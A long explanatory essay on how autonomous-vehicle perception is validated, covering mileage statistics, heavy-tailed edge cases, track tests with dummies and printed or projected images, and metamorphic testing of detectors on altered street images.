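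Even cars safer than human drivers would often fail this test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one with half the human death rate would have a 22 per cent chance. A car would need to be about 28 times as safe as human drivers to have a 90 per cent chance.

RAND's larger figures answer harder questions, in which deaths do occur and the tester has to count them.

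| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Deaths expected during the test |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | none allowed |
| A fleet that really is 20% safer than humans is safer (50% chance of success) | 5 billion | about 43 |
| The death rate, to within 20% of its value | 8.8 billion | about 96 |
| A fleet that really is 20% safer is safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | about 99 |
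| A fleet that really is 5% safer is safer (80% chance of success) | 215 billion | about 2,200 |

More frequent events need far less driving. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles, and for reported crashes it is 1.6 million, which a robotaxi fleet in service can drive. Showing that a car brakes hard for a picture less than once in a million miles would take 3 million miles without such a stop. Those miles would have to include adverts as often as the car will meet them in service, so 3 million miles of motorway driving would provide very little evidence of how the car responds to film posters.

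Kalra and Paddock call their own results optimistic. They treat the human death rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and a lower rate requires more test driving. Koopman raises further objections in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Every change in the environment and every software update, which he suggests may be weekly, potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it. The human rate is hard to determine because it varies with many conditions, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as their own driving in easy conditions against an average that includes hard ones. He also thinks a good average is not enough if the risk falls heavily on particular people or comes from negligent driving.

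The most serious objection to the calculation concerns updates. RAND's fleet of 100 cars drives about 420,000 miles a week, so driving 275 million miles between weekly updates would take about 65,000 cars. Not every update should reset the count to zero, because a change to the passenger display doesn't affect how the car detects people. But retraining a detector can change the score of everything it detects, including things it used to get right. A developer who wants to count the miles driven before retraining needs a separate argument for including them.

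### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

Test driving also lets engineers find and fix faults. How much safer this makes a car depends on how many different faults there are. Koopman shows this by comparing two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. In one, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In the other, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

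Suppose test cars meet one surprise per million miles and drive a billion miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. They will meet about 1,000 surprises, whether there are 100 equally common kinds or 100,000. With 100 kinds, each appears about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. With 100,000 kinds, the cars meet about 995 of them, or 1 per cent. Even if every fix works, the other 99 per cent remain, and the rate improves only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

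Koopman calls this process "drive/fail/fix", and argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a heavy tail could keep it from ever making the vehicles acceptably safe. If there are 100 kinds of edge case, a 95 per cent chance of meeting each at least once takes about 760 million miles. With 100,000 kinds, it takes about 1.4 trillion miles, roughly half of what all American drivers cover in a year. Calculating these distances is an example of the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until every card in a set has turned up. Roßberg and colleagues use it to decide when a collection of highway scenarios is complete. They allow for a category nobody has seen yet by adding one with an assumed probability, so their answer depends on that assumption.

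Nobody knows which of the two worlds real streets resemble. Koopman's slide labels the real world a heavy-tailed distribution, but with a question mark. Test data can help distinguish the two, using an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's. If testing has produced n surprises, and f₁ kinds of surprise have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is approximately f₁ / n.

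This is because a surprise picked at random from the record and treated as the latest would have been new to the testers only if the record contains no other surprise of its kind. The share of surprises for which this is true is f₁ / n. The expected counts in Koopman's two worlds are as follows.

| Test miles | Surprises | Kinds seen once, if there are 100 | Kinds seen once, if there are 100,000 |
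|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 990 |

After 10 million miles the two worlds look the same. After 100 million, the Good–Turing estimate is 37 per cent in the world with fewer kinds and nearly 100 per cent in the world with 100,000, so a developer can tell them apart long before seeing every kind. Dividing f₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, by miles driven instead of by the number of surprises gives the rate at which unseen kinds will turn up. In the world with 100,000 kinds, this is 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million, the same rate Koopman gets by assuming that everything seen so far has been fixed.

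The estimate is poor when it is based on few surprises. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at a little over 0.6 / n, where n is the number of surprises. The typical error is therefore up to 25 percentage points with ten surprises and up to 2.5 points with a thousand. A company whose cars rarely fail will take a long time to record a thousand surprises.

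A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one kind, because the estimate depends on that choice. The four press reports of cars and software fooled by pictures involve actors on a bus, cyclists on a van, a radio host on a bus and a stop sign on a T-shirt. If all four count as "picture mistaken for the real thing", no kind has appeared only once and the estimate is zero. If the kinds are pictured pedestrians, pictured cyclists and pictured signs, two of the four cases are the only ones of their kind and the estimate is 50 per cent. If every picture is its own kind, the estimate is 100 per cent. Four cases that happened to reach the newspapers are not a random sample, so none of these figures is a valid estimate for real cars, but a developer with a thousand cases also has to decide how to group them.

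Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the effect on data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. Each time, a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They found nearly the same figure for 275 hospital admissions and take the match as a sign that the method is general. It could also just mean that any small dataset has too few examples per category when divided finely enough.

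*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers, among other options, a more useful definition: a failure is new if the fixes already made for earlier failures would not have prevented it. The pictures on the bus and the van are therefore one kind of failure if a check for flat surfaces prevents both. The stop sign on the shirt is another kind, because real stop signs are also flat and so that check would not prevent it.

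Their paper also addresses when to stop testing. A tester who recalculates the estimate every week and stops at the first low value will sometimes stop because of a lucky week. Li and colleagues avoid this by imagining a gambler who bets that new failures have become rarer than some limit ε. Each test without a new failure increases the gambler's money slightly, and each new failure takes away a large part of it. For 95 per cent confidence, testing can stop once the money has grown twentyfold. In the simplest version of the bet, with no new failures, this takes about 3/ε tests, the same formula as for miles.

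The method needs only a record of when new kinds of failure appear, so it suits a developer who fixes each fault at once and never sees it repeat. It assumes that the fixes don't create new faults. Li and colleagues tested it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with 538 categories of failure. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that fewer than one session in ten would bring a new kind of failure. A limit of one in ten would be useless for driving, and a limit of one new kind of fatal failure per 100 million miles would again require 300 million miles of driving.

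Both the Good–Turing estimate and the newer method assume that the tests resemble later use, or differ from it in a way the tester can calculate. A company that moves to a new city, for example, does not know how often the buses there carry life-size pictures of actors. Both methods also count a harmless stop and a fatal crash as one failure each.

### Too few examples to learn from

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng disagree with the emphasis on heavy tails. They call the shape of the distribution "not essential" and argue that the problem is that safety-critical events are rare at all. They are right about checking a finished car, because the failure-free distance is the same in both of Koopman's worlds. But the shape matters a great deal when deciding whether finding and fixing faults will ever make the car safe.

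Rare dangers are hard for a network to learn from during training. The training software adjusts the network's weights one batch of examples at a time, using the gradient, which is the average of the changes that would reduce the loss on each example. Suppose that only one frame in a million teaches the network anything about a certain danger. If each batch has 1,000 frames, about 999 in 1,000 batches will contain no such frame. When a batch does contain one, the other frames also change the weights, in various directions. Those changes cancel out in the long run, but in any one batch they far outweigh the useful change.

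Liu and Feng compare this average with one in which the ordinary frames count as zero. Both have the same expected value, but the variance of the first is larger by a factor of at least 1/q, where q is the share of useful frames. With one useful frame in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the random error at least a thousand times. They call this exponential growth, but they measure rarity as a logarithm, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/q.

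The proof needs two assumptions that may not both hold at the same time for a pedestrian detector. The first is that ordinary frames contribute nothing on average, which is believable late in training, when the network already handles ordinary streets. The second is that the size of the gradient does not depend on whether a frame is rare. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random, but at that stage a detector learns nearly everything from ordinary frames. They say they chose these assumptions to simplify the analysis and that the variance would still grow dramatically if ordinary frames contributed almost nothing. The exact factor is therefore not a prediction for any real detector, though the variance probably does tend to grow.

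Liu and Feng also note that methods for training on unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually cope with ratios of common to rare examples up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. At the human death rate, a fleet would drive around 100 million miles for each fatal crash, according to an earlier version of their paper (Liu and Feng, 2022).

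Posters of people are common in cities, so a developer who wants thousands of labelled examples can collect them. A real person standing in front of a poster of a crowd is much rarer, and mistaking that person for part of the poster is more dangerous. A network that has learned from thousands of posters to give printed people low scores may have been trained on almost no scenes where one of the figures is real and can step into the road.

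Liu and Feng suggest training on the rare events alone, collecting or simulating more of them, or designing the car so that dangerous situations arise less often. One way to collect them is what Tesla has called shadow mode, in which software compares its decisions with a human driver's and saves the moments when they differ. If the human drives calmly past a bus when the software would have braked, the developer gets a useful example. Tesla has published no details, so outsiders can't judge how well this works. Developers also have to decide which rare events matter. Liu and Feng warn in the 2022 version of their paper that crashes are not enough, because a network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing.

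### Whether anyone needs the full list

One can object that this sets an impossible standard. No human driver has seen a list of 9.5 × 10^13 scenes, and Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. A trained network also handles scenes that were not in its training data, or it would fail at every new street corner. Koopman, who made the heavy tail a common worry in this field, agrees that a full list is unnecessary. In his 2026 essay, he writes that the safety question "was never about catching them all". He cares about whether developers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

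This is a good answer to the argument from combinations. Most of those scenes differ in ways that do not affect the detector, so the number of scenes is a poor guide to the number of failures. It also weakens the argument from the heavy tail, which assumes that every fix removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and a fix for one member works for the whole family. Each family then turns up once per 100 million miles, and a billion test miles would find nearly all of them. If each fix covers only ten kinds, the same billion miles improve the rate only from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.1 million.

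The disagreement is therefore about how well a fix for one case works on similar cases, which a developer can measure. For printed people, the developer could train a detector on pictures of people on buses only, then count its false positives on vans, billboards, murals and shop windows. If false positives fall nearly as much there as on buses, the fix works on similar cases too. The developer would also have to check that the detector still finds real people standing in front of pictures. However, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If a fix can fail on the case it was meant for, developers should not assume that it works on similar ones.

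Generalisation also causes some of the failures, including the one involving the printed actor. A model that generalises well on average may therefore still generalise wrongly in particular cases.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. Pal and colleagues split a model's overall accuracy into its accuracy in conditions with enough training examples and its accuracy in the rest, each weighted by how often those conditions occur. Suppose 95 per cent of a car's driving is in familiar conditions, where its detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time in the other 5 per cent. Its overall accuracy is 99.4 per cent, even though it gets one case in ten wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Anyone who relies on generalisation has to report accuracy in unfamiliar conditions separately, using tests on kinds of scene deliberately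 kept out of training.

Remaining risk also depends on how much harm each failure does. Pal and colleagues propose weighting every poorly covered condition by its consequences, so that missing a road worker counts for more than stopping for a poster. Somebody has to choose those weights, and can only guess them for conditions nobody has encountered. Li and colleagues concede that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

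Failures can also occur together. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider the argument that a company can watch for near misses and unusual events and respond before a similar one causes harm. They say this argument would have to account for many cars meeting the same edge case at once. A film's advertising campaign can cause this, because a new poster can appear on hundreds of buses in the same week. A thousand cars running the same software may then all make the same mistake before an engineer has looked at the first report. The formula n ≈ 3/p assumes independent miles, and miles driven before the campaign are weak evidence of how the cars will perform in the week it starts.

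The mileage problem also applies to claims about the remaining risk of death. To show directly that unseen kinds of failure cause less than one death per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive about 300 million miles without such a death and without materially changing the software. No company can drive that far before launch. The direct evidence available by then covers milder and more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses. A developer who relies on it has to show that these events have the same causes as the fatal ones.

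## Experiments with real cars and physical props

Unusual pictures may take a long time to turn up in traffic, but on a closed road a tester can choose the picture and repeat the run. The tester can also do a control run without the picture to check that the car no longer brakes. Some of the most widely reported tests lack this control.

### A projected pedestrian and a stop sign on a screen

Around 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested how Teslas respond to images of objects that aren't really there. The first test car was a Model X with Hardware 2.5, a generation of Tesla's computer and cameras. It also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. The researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the car towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The car's display showed a pedestrian,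 and the car braked by itself to 14 mph (23 km/h).

The braking would not have saved a real person standing there. The system may have dropped the detection as the car came closer and its view of the projection changed, but only the car's log could confirm this. The researchers don't say how many runs they made or describe a run on the same road with the projector off, so the display is the best evidence that the picture caused the braking.

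The radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid object to detect, yet the car braked. The researchers concluded that such systems rely on the camera to avoid missing a real pedestrian. In effect, the camera can trigger braking alone. Tesla has since removed the radar because its chief executive, Elon Musk, ordered it over engineers' objections, according to Electrek's *Everyone's missing the point of the Tesla Vision vs. LiDAR*. A newer Tesla would have to reject the projection using only camera images.

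The same team measured how long an image must be visible for a Model X to react to it. They showed a stop sign on a screen two metres in front of the car, for between a single video frame and a full second. The car recognised the sign in all 105 appearances that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or about ten frames. This puts the true recognition rate above 97 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for that sign on that screen. The delay is consistent with a tracker that requires several detections in a row. A car at 18 mph travels a little over 3 metres in that time.

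In the last experiment, a Model X with the newer Hardware 3 drove along a closed campus road on Autopilot. A 42-inch television, meant to represent a roadside billboard but placed in the road, played an advert into which the researchers had inserted a stop sign for 500 milliseconds. The car showed a stop sign on its display and stopped in the middle of the road. It may have stopped because of the television rather than the sign, since a car ought to stop for a television in the road anyway. The researchers do not report a run with the unaltered advert, which would have helped show which one caused the stop.

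### Ordinary pictures as a control

A newer experiment does include controls, though its main tests were in software. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) describe AdvRoad, a method for generating posters that look like a patch of road but make camera-based detectors report a vehicle there. They tested it on 3D detectors, which give each object a position in metres as well as a type. For comparison, they also tried ordinary pictures of vehicles that weren't designed to deceive a detector. These are closer to a bus advert than the generated posters are.

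The researchers took 1,000 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset and chose two empty patches of road in each, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They calculated how a 2-by-4-metre picture lying flat on each patch would appear in the car's camera images, and drew it in. This gave 2,000 trials for each type of picture. They also ran the detectors on the same patches with no picture and with a random pattern.

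A trial counted as a false detection if the detector reported an object whose centre was within a set distance of the picture's centre. The limit ranged from 0.5 metres to 2 metres, the distance from the picture's centre to its end. The size and direction of the reported vehicle did not matter, because a car may brake for any obstacle in roughly that place.

| Detector | No picture, within 2 m | Random pattern, within 2 m | Vehicle picture, within 2 m | Vehicle picture, within 0.5 m |
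|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 6.3% |
| BEVDet-SwinT | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| BEVDet4D-R50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| BEVDet4D-SwinT | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| BEVFormer-R50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| BEVFormer-SwinT | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 4.3% |

The rate with no picture is not quite zero because a real vehicle nearby sometimes falls within the 2 metres. The random pattern raises the rate only a little for most detectors, so the false vehicles come mainly from what the picture shows, not from the presence of an odd object on the road. BEVDet4D and BEVFormer both use earlier frames as well as the current one, but BEVDet4D-R50 has the highest rate in the table and BEVFormer-R50 the lowest. Using several frames evidently does not determine whether a detector rejects a flat picture.

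These rates probably overstate how often a car would brake. Wang and colleagues counted every detection with a confidence score above 0.1, but a car's software may act only on much higher scores. They also did not require a tracker to confirm the object over several frames. On the other hand, a picture lying flat looks squashed from a car, while one printed on the side of a bus would look more natural and might be detected more often. The experiment did not test upright pictures or pictures of people.

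The team also printed one of its generated posters on banner fabric and filmed it outdoors with a camera on its test platform. A detector the team had trained for that camera falsely reported a vehicle in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49 per cent) and in 78 of 276 in shade (28 per cent). The team used the platform's lidar only to help label the training data. The paper's physical tests covered only the generated poster, so the 30 per cent figure for ordinary vehicle pictures comes from digital tests alone. Neither test measured whether a car would brake.

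Wang and colleagues also tested whether retraining helps detectors resist such posters. An earlier method produces a single, conspicuous poster that fooled BEVDet in 91 per cent of trials. After two further rounds of training with such posters included, the poster's success rate fell below 2 per cent. AdvRoad generates many different posters, and these still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time after the same kind of retraining. Retraining was therefore less effective against varied posters than against a single one. Film adverts vary even more, although nobody optimises them to fool a detector.

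### Reflective clothing and missed pedestrians

Experiments with props can also expose false negatives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested whether clothes that make people conspicuous to drivers also help automatic emergency braking. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports 167 runs with three 2023 models. All three detect pedestrians with cameras, and two also have radar.

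Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult dummy walked across from one side or the other. The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs. The researchers also varied the lighting at the crossing between none, 10 lux and 20 lux (the level US guidance recommends). They ran up to three tests in each condition, stopping sooner if a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly came close to a full stop.

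The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent of 59, and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent of 53 (one run). For each type of clothing, the institute reports speed lost before impact, not collisions. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the following averages for low-beam headlights.

| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
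|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average of 0 per cent in this table means that the car hit the dummy at full speed in every run. The Honda therefore had a collision rate of 100 per cent with the jacket and with the strips, whatever the lighting, and so did the Mazda with the strips. The Forester hit the dummy only in runs with the strips.

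The fairest comparison is at 20 lux, because without street lighting the Honda did not slow for black clothes either. At 20 lux, the Honda slowed by 39 per cent for the dummy in black but did not slow for the dummy in the jacket. The Mazda slowed by 84 per cent for the dummy in black but did not slow when the strips were added, although they covered only a small part of the same black clothes.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have made the dummy look like separate pieces instead of one human form, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, the camera may have recorded mostly a set of bright bars even though the dummy had a body, which is the reverse of the printed actor, a complete outline with no body. Because each condition had so few runs, the smaller differences in the table, such as the Honda slowing less for white clothes when the light was better, may be due to chance.

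The study also does not show how a car responds to actual road workers, who wear their strips on fluorescent fabric, not on black. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports a test with a full high-visibility outfit of the kind road crews wear. Four newer cars each made five runs per condition at 40 km/h, using low beams without street lighting at night. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

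| Car | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Across the four cars, the outfit made almost no difference at night: they avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs without it and 13 of 20 with it. But the Accord braked in three of its five runs with ordinary clothes and in none of its five with the outfit. If clothing had no effect, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that all three braking runs were ones with ordinary clothes, so this result is weak by itself. It is more convincing alongside the result for the CR-V, another Honda, which never slowed for the reflective jacket. Koopman's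 team had found that a much earlier perception system had similar trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing.

In the daytime tests, the Tesla's emergency braking never activated for the dummy in ordinary clothes. The car slowed only because the driver lifted off the accelerator, as the procedure required after a warning. AAA explains that this slowing was enough to avoid a collision, but the car still hit the dummy at about 26 km/h in two of the five runs.

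Such results go out of date quickly. In 2019, AAA ran the night-time test on earlier versions of the same four models, which hit the dummy in all 16 runs without braking.

### The painted wall

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, drove a Tesla towards a polystyrene wall painted to look like the road ahead, with a child-sized dummy behind it. Tangermann reports in Futurism that the car went through the wall and hit the dummy. The painting showed an empty road, so the error was a false negative.

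*Tesla's Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* (Rivard, 2025) identifies the cars as a Model Y on Autopilot and a Lexus RX with added lidar. The wall was one of six tests. The Tesla avoided the dummy when it stood in the road, ran out, or stood in front of bright lights. It failed in artificial fog and rain, which Electrek describes as far heavier than drivers usually encounter. The Lexus passed all six tests.

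Viewers soon disputed what software had been running. Rober's title called the Tesla a "self driving car", but he used Autopilot, which he named at the start of the video. He did not use Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver's supervision. The Express Tribune cites a post claiming that no system was on when the car hit the wall.

Rober published raw footage and said, according to NDTV, that Autopilot switched itself off 17 frames before impact while his feet were off the pedals. At 30 frames per second, that is a little under 0.6 seconds. Even hard braking in that time would slow the car by only about 16 km/h, so the switch-off doesn't explain why the car failed to brake earlier. His account is plausible, since ZME Science reports that US regulators found 16 crashes in which Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

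Rober edited the video from several takes, and Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, supplied the Lexus. Electrek notes that Luminar's share price rose 65 per cent in the following week. These facts were a reason for someone without a lidar sponsor to repeat the test, though they don't show that the result was wrong.

Kyle Paul, another video maker, did so within days. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that Paul used FSD in every run, on a closed course, with a truck supporting the wall. A Model Y with Hardware 3 and FSD version 12.5.4.2 failed to detect the wall in several attempts, and Paul had to brake each time. Futurism quotes him as having "no doubt" that the car would have gone through the wall. In several runs, a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13.2.8 showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself.

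The older car also failed with FSD on, which answers the complaint about Autopilot. But the computer, cameras, software and vehicle all differed between the two sets of runs, so the results don't show what made the newer vehicle succeed. MotorBiscuit also points out that the Cybertruck drove in the evening. A painted daytime road may not have matched the real one as the light changed. Carscoops adds that Paul used no dummy or artificial rain, so he repeated only one of the six tests.

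Cameras can in principle detect a painted wall without lidar, because a flat picture changes differently from a real road as the car approaches. If the car drives 10 metres towards a wall 40 metres away, everything painted on the wall grows in the image by a third. A real tree 200 metres away would grow by only about 5 per cent. Software that compares successive frames could use this difference, but Tesla has not said whether FSD 13 does.

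### What a test dummy has to look like

Rober, IIHS and AAA all used dummies, and the cars that braked for them were right to do so. Official braking tests also use dummies, because testing with real people would be dangerous. A car therefore has to brake for a dummy on the test track but ignore a picture of a person on the side of a bus.

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a recommendation called J3116 for such dummies. Kidd and Spivey explain that requirements of this kind are meant to make the dummy appear human to various sensors. AAA's dummy was built like an average man, 180 centimetres tall and 51 wide, with jointed limbs. It stood on a low, satellite-guided platform that added about 8 centimetres to its height and carried it across the road at walking pace.

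A pedestrian dummy has to meet different requirements for each sensor. For the camera, it needs human proportions, ordinary clothes and legs that swing. Foam and thin plastic reflect little radar, so a dummy made of them needs added material to return an echo about as strong as a human body's, but weaker than a metal post's. The legs must also swing for radar, because a walking person's legs move faster and slower than the trunk and spread the echo over a range of speeds. This spread is weakest in the crossing test, where the legs swing across the radar's line of sight. Lidar uses infrared light, and two fabrics that look equally black can reflect very different amounts of it, so the dummy's surface has to reflect infrared about as well as real clothes and skin do.

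A life-size print looks like the dummy to a camera, but it has no depth or moving legs, so a developer can make a car reject flat pictures without failing the dummy tests. Making it reject everything that is not alive would be a mistake. For example, a car that used a thermal camera and braked only for warm bodies would ignore the bus advert but also drive into an unheated dummy. In effect, the tests reward braking for any solid object shaped like a person, including a shop mannequin.

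A pass is limited evidence, partly because there are few runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A pass also covers only one set of clothes. IIHS's standard dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and before 2024 the CR-V earned an "advanced" rating for night-time performance with them. In the clothing study it hit the dummy in most runs. Differences in lighting and headlights between the two tests may partly explain the worse result, but Kidd and Spivey warn that the dummy requirements "may encourage narrow design" of detection software, and they recommend that testing organisations vary the clothes.

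Dummy tests are still useful. Earlier IIHS research found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking have 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, so the ability to brake for dummies carries over at least in part to people. The same research found a negligible effect on dark roads.

A dummy test alone does not measure false positives, since a car that braked for every human shape, printed or solid, would pass it. Some vehicle regulations include separate checks for false activation. None of the experiments described here put a life-size printed person on the side of a bus, although a tester could do this with existing equipment. One set of runs would use the dummy alone, another a full-size photograph of it on a parked bus, and a third the dummy standing in front of that photograph. The car should brake in the first and third and drive past in the second. It would take 59 faultless runs per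 set, or 177 in all, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car gets each one wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. That total is ten more than IIHS made for its clothing study.

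## Altered images and simulated roads

Software can paste a person into 177 recorded street images in about two minutes, while driving past a photograph on a parked bus 177 times could take a test team days. Determining what the perception system should report for each altered image is harder. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) cites a figure of more than 90 minutes of human work to label one street image in detail. At that rate, labeling 177 images would take over 265 hours. Testers therefore prefer changes whose effect on the correct answer they know in advance.

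### Checking the change instead of the answer

Metamorphic testing checks how a program's output changes when its input changes. For example, a programmer who does not know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2, because the two sines are equal. If the values differ, at least one of them is wrong.

Testers base the rules for a perception system on what they know about streets. Suppose the system reports a bus and one adult at the kerb in a recorded frame.

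| Change to the image | Correct change to the list of objects |
|---|---|
| Paste a picture of an actor on the side of the bus | none |
| Paste the same actor on the road in front of the bus | one more pedestrian, at that place |
| Repaint the bus from red to green | none |
| Mirror the image | the same objects, with left and right swapped |

Both tests with the actor are needed because a detector that ignores every human shape near a bus would pass the test with the picture but miss the man on the road.

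Both tests can use the same cut-out of a man, pasted with his shoes on the road to represent a real pedestrian or partway up the side of the bus to represent a picture. The picture should also slant with the panel it is on, and the real pedestrian should cast a shadow on the road. Without such cues, a camera-only system has little information to tell the two apart, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how it would handle real adverts.

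For cars with lidar, the picture test is easier to set up than a test with a real man. An advert doesn't change the shape of a bus, so the recorded lidar and radar data stay correct and the tester edits only the camera image. To add a real man, the tester also has to move dozens of lidar points from the side of the bus to the front of his body and change the radar data to match.

A test that compares the system's outputs before and after an image is altered will pass if the system misses a child both times. A tester can avoid this by starting from a labelled image and changing the labels along with the image.

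### Pasting cars and people into recorded streets

In what Woodlief and colleagues call semantic mutation, a tool alters a recorded image and makes the matching change to its human-made labels. When the tool pastes a car into the image, for example, it also marks the car's pixels as "car" in the labels. The perception system passes if its output for the altered image differs from the altered labels by less than a small tolerance.

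The images came from Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street scenes. The tool altered them by adding a car, adding a person or recolouring a car. It cut each new car or person out of another Cityscapes image and pasted it at the same pixel position. It did this only if the two images had similar perspective, their brightness matched to within about 2 per cent and the lower left corner of the object's box was on the road. It did not add shadows.

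The researchers made 50,000 images of each kind and ran five perception systems on all 150,000. These systems assign a category to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and were the five highest-ranked on Cityscapes with public code and trained models. The researchers counted a failure when the share of correctly labelled pixels was at least one percentage point lower than for the unaltered image.

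The five systems failed 1,210 times in 750,000 runs, or about 0.16 per cent. Added cars caused 877 of the failures, added people 280 and new colours 53. In one case, a pasted person hid part of a bus, and a system called EfficientPS relabelled the bus as a train. In another, a pasted car hid part of a truck, and EfficientPS labelled some of the truck as building, which lowered its score by 23 points. The two systems that ranked highest on the ordinary benchmark, EfficientPS and NVIDIA's, had the most failures, with 477 and 211 respectively.

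Some of the failures occurred because the tool produced unrealistic images. It pasted one car on top of a person walking a dog, and put others in the wrong perspective or light. The three researchers inspected every failure of five points or more and a tenth of the smaller ones, and rejected an image if any of them found it unrealistic. For the two systems with the most failures, they rejected about half of the failures above ten points. They also trained a network to filter out unrealistic images, but it could not tell them from realistic ones.

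The one-point limit is a bigger problem for pedestrian safety, which should be tested by counting missed people rather than pixels. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels. An adult 200 pixels tall and 60 wide covers at most 12,000 of them, or 0.6 per cent, so a system could miss that person entirely and the drop would still count as noise. Many of the 280 failures with added people probably involved a large figure or an error that spread to something bigger, as with the bus.

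Woodlief and colleagues did not paste pictures onto vehicles, but a tester could do so with Cityscapes because its annotators outlined both people and buses. The tool would look for an image with a large, visible bus side, paste a person onto it, slanted to match, and leave the labels unchanged.

### Blurring an image to find weak detections

A change can also be small, such as a slight blur or some random noise. Suppose a detector keeps pedestrians who score above 0.5, and gives people in dark coats about 0.9 and people in yellow jackets about 0.58. It finds both groups in clear images, so its miss rate looks fine. If a blur lowers every score by 0.1, people in yellow jackets score about 0.48 and the detector misses them, but it still finds those in dark coats.

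The tester then looks for what the people missed after the blur have in common. If 40 of 1,000 people in the images wear yellow, and 24 of the 30 missed are among them, the blur has made the detector miss 60 per cent of the people in yellow and 0.6 per cent of everyone else. The tester can find the 30 without labels by comparing the detector's outputs before and after the blur, but somebody has to notice that most of them wear yellow. Recolouring the jackets in the same images would then show whether colour is the cause.

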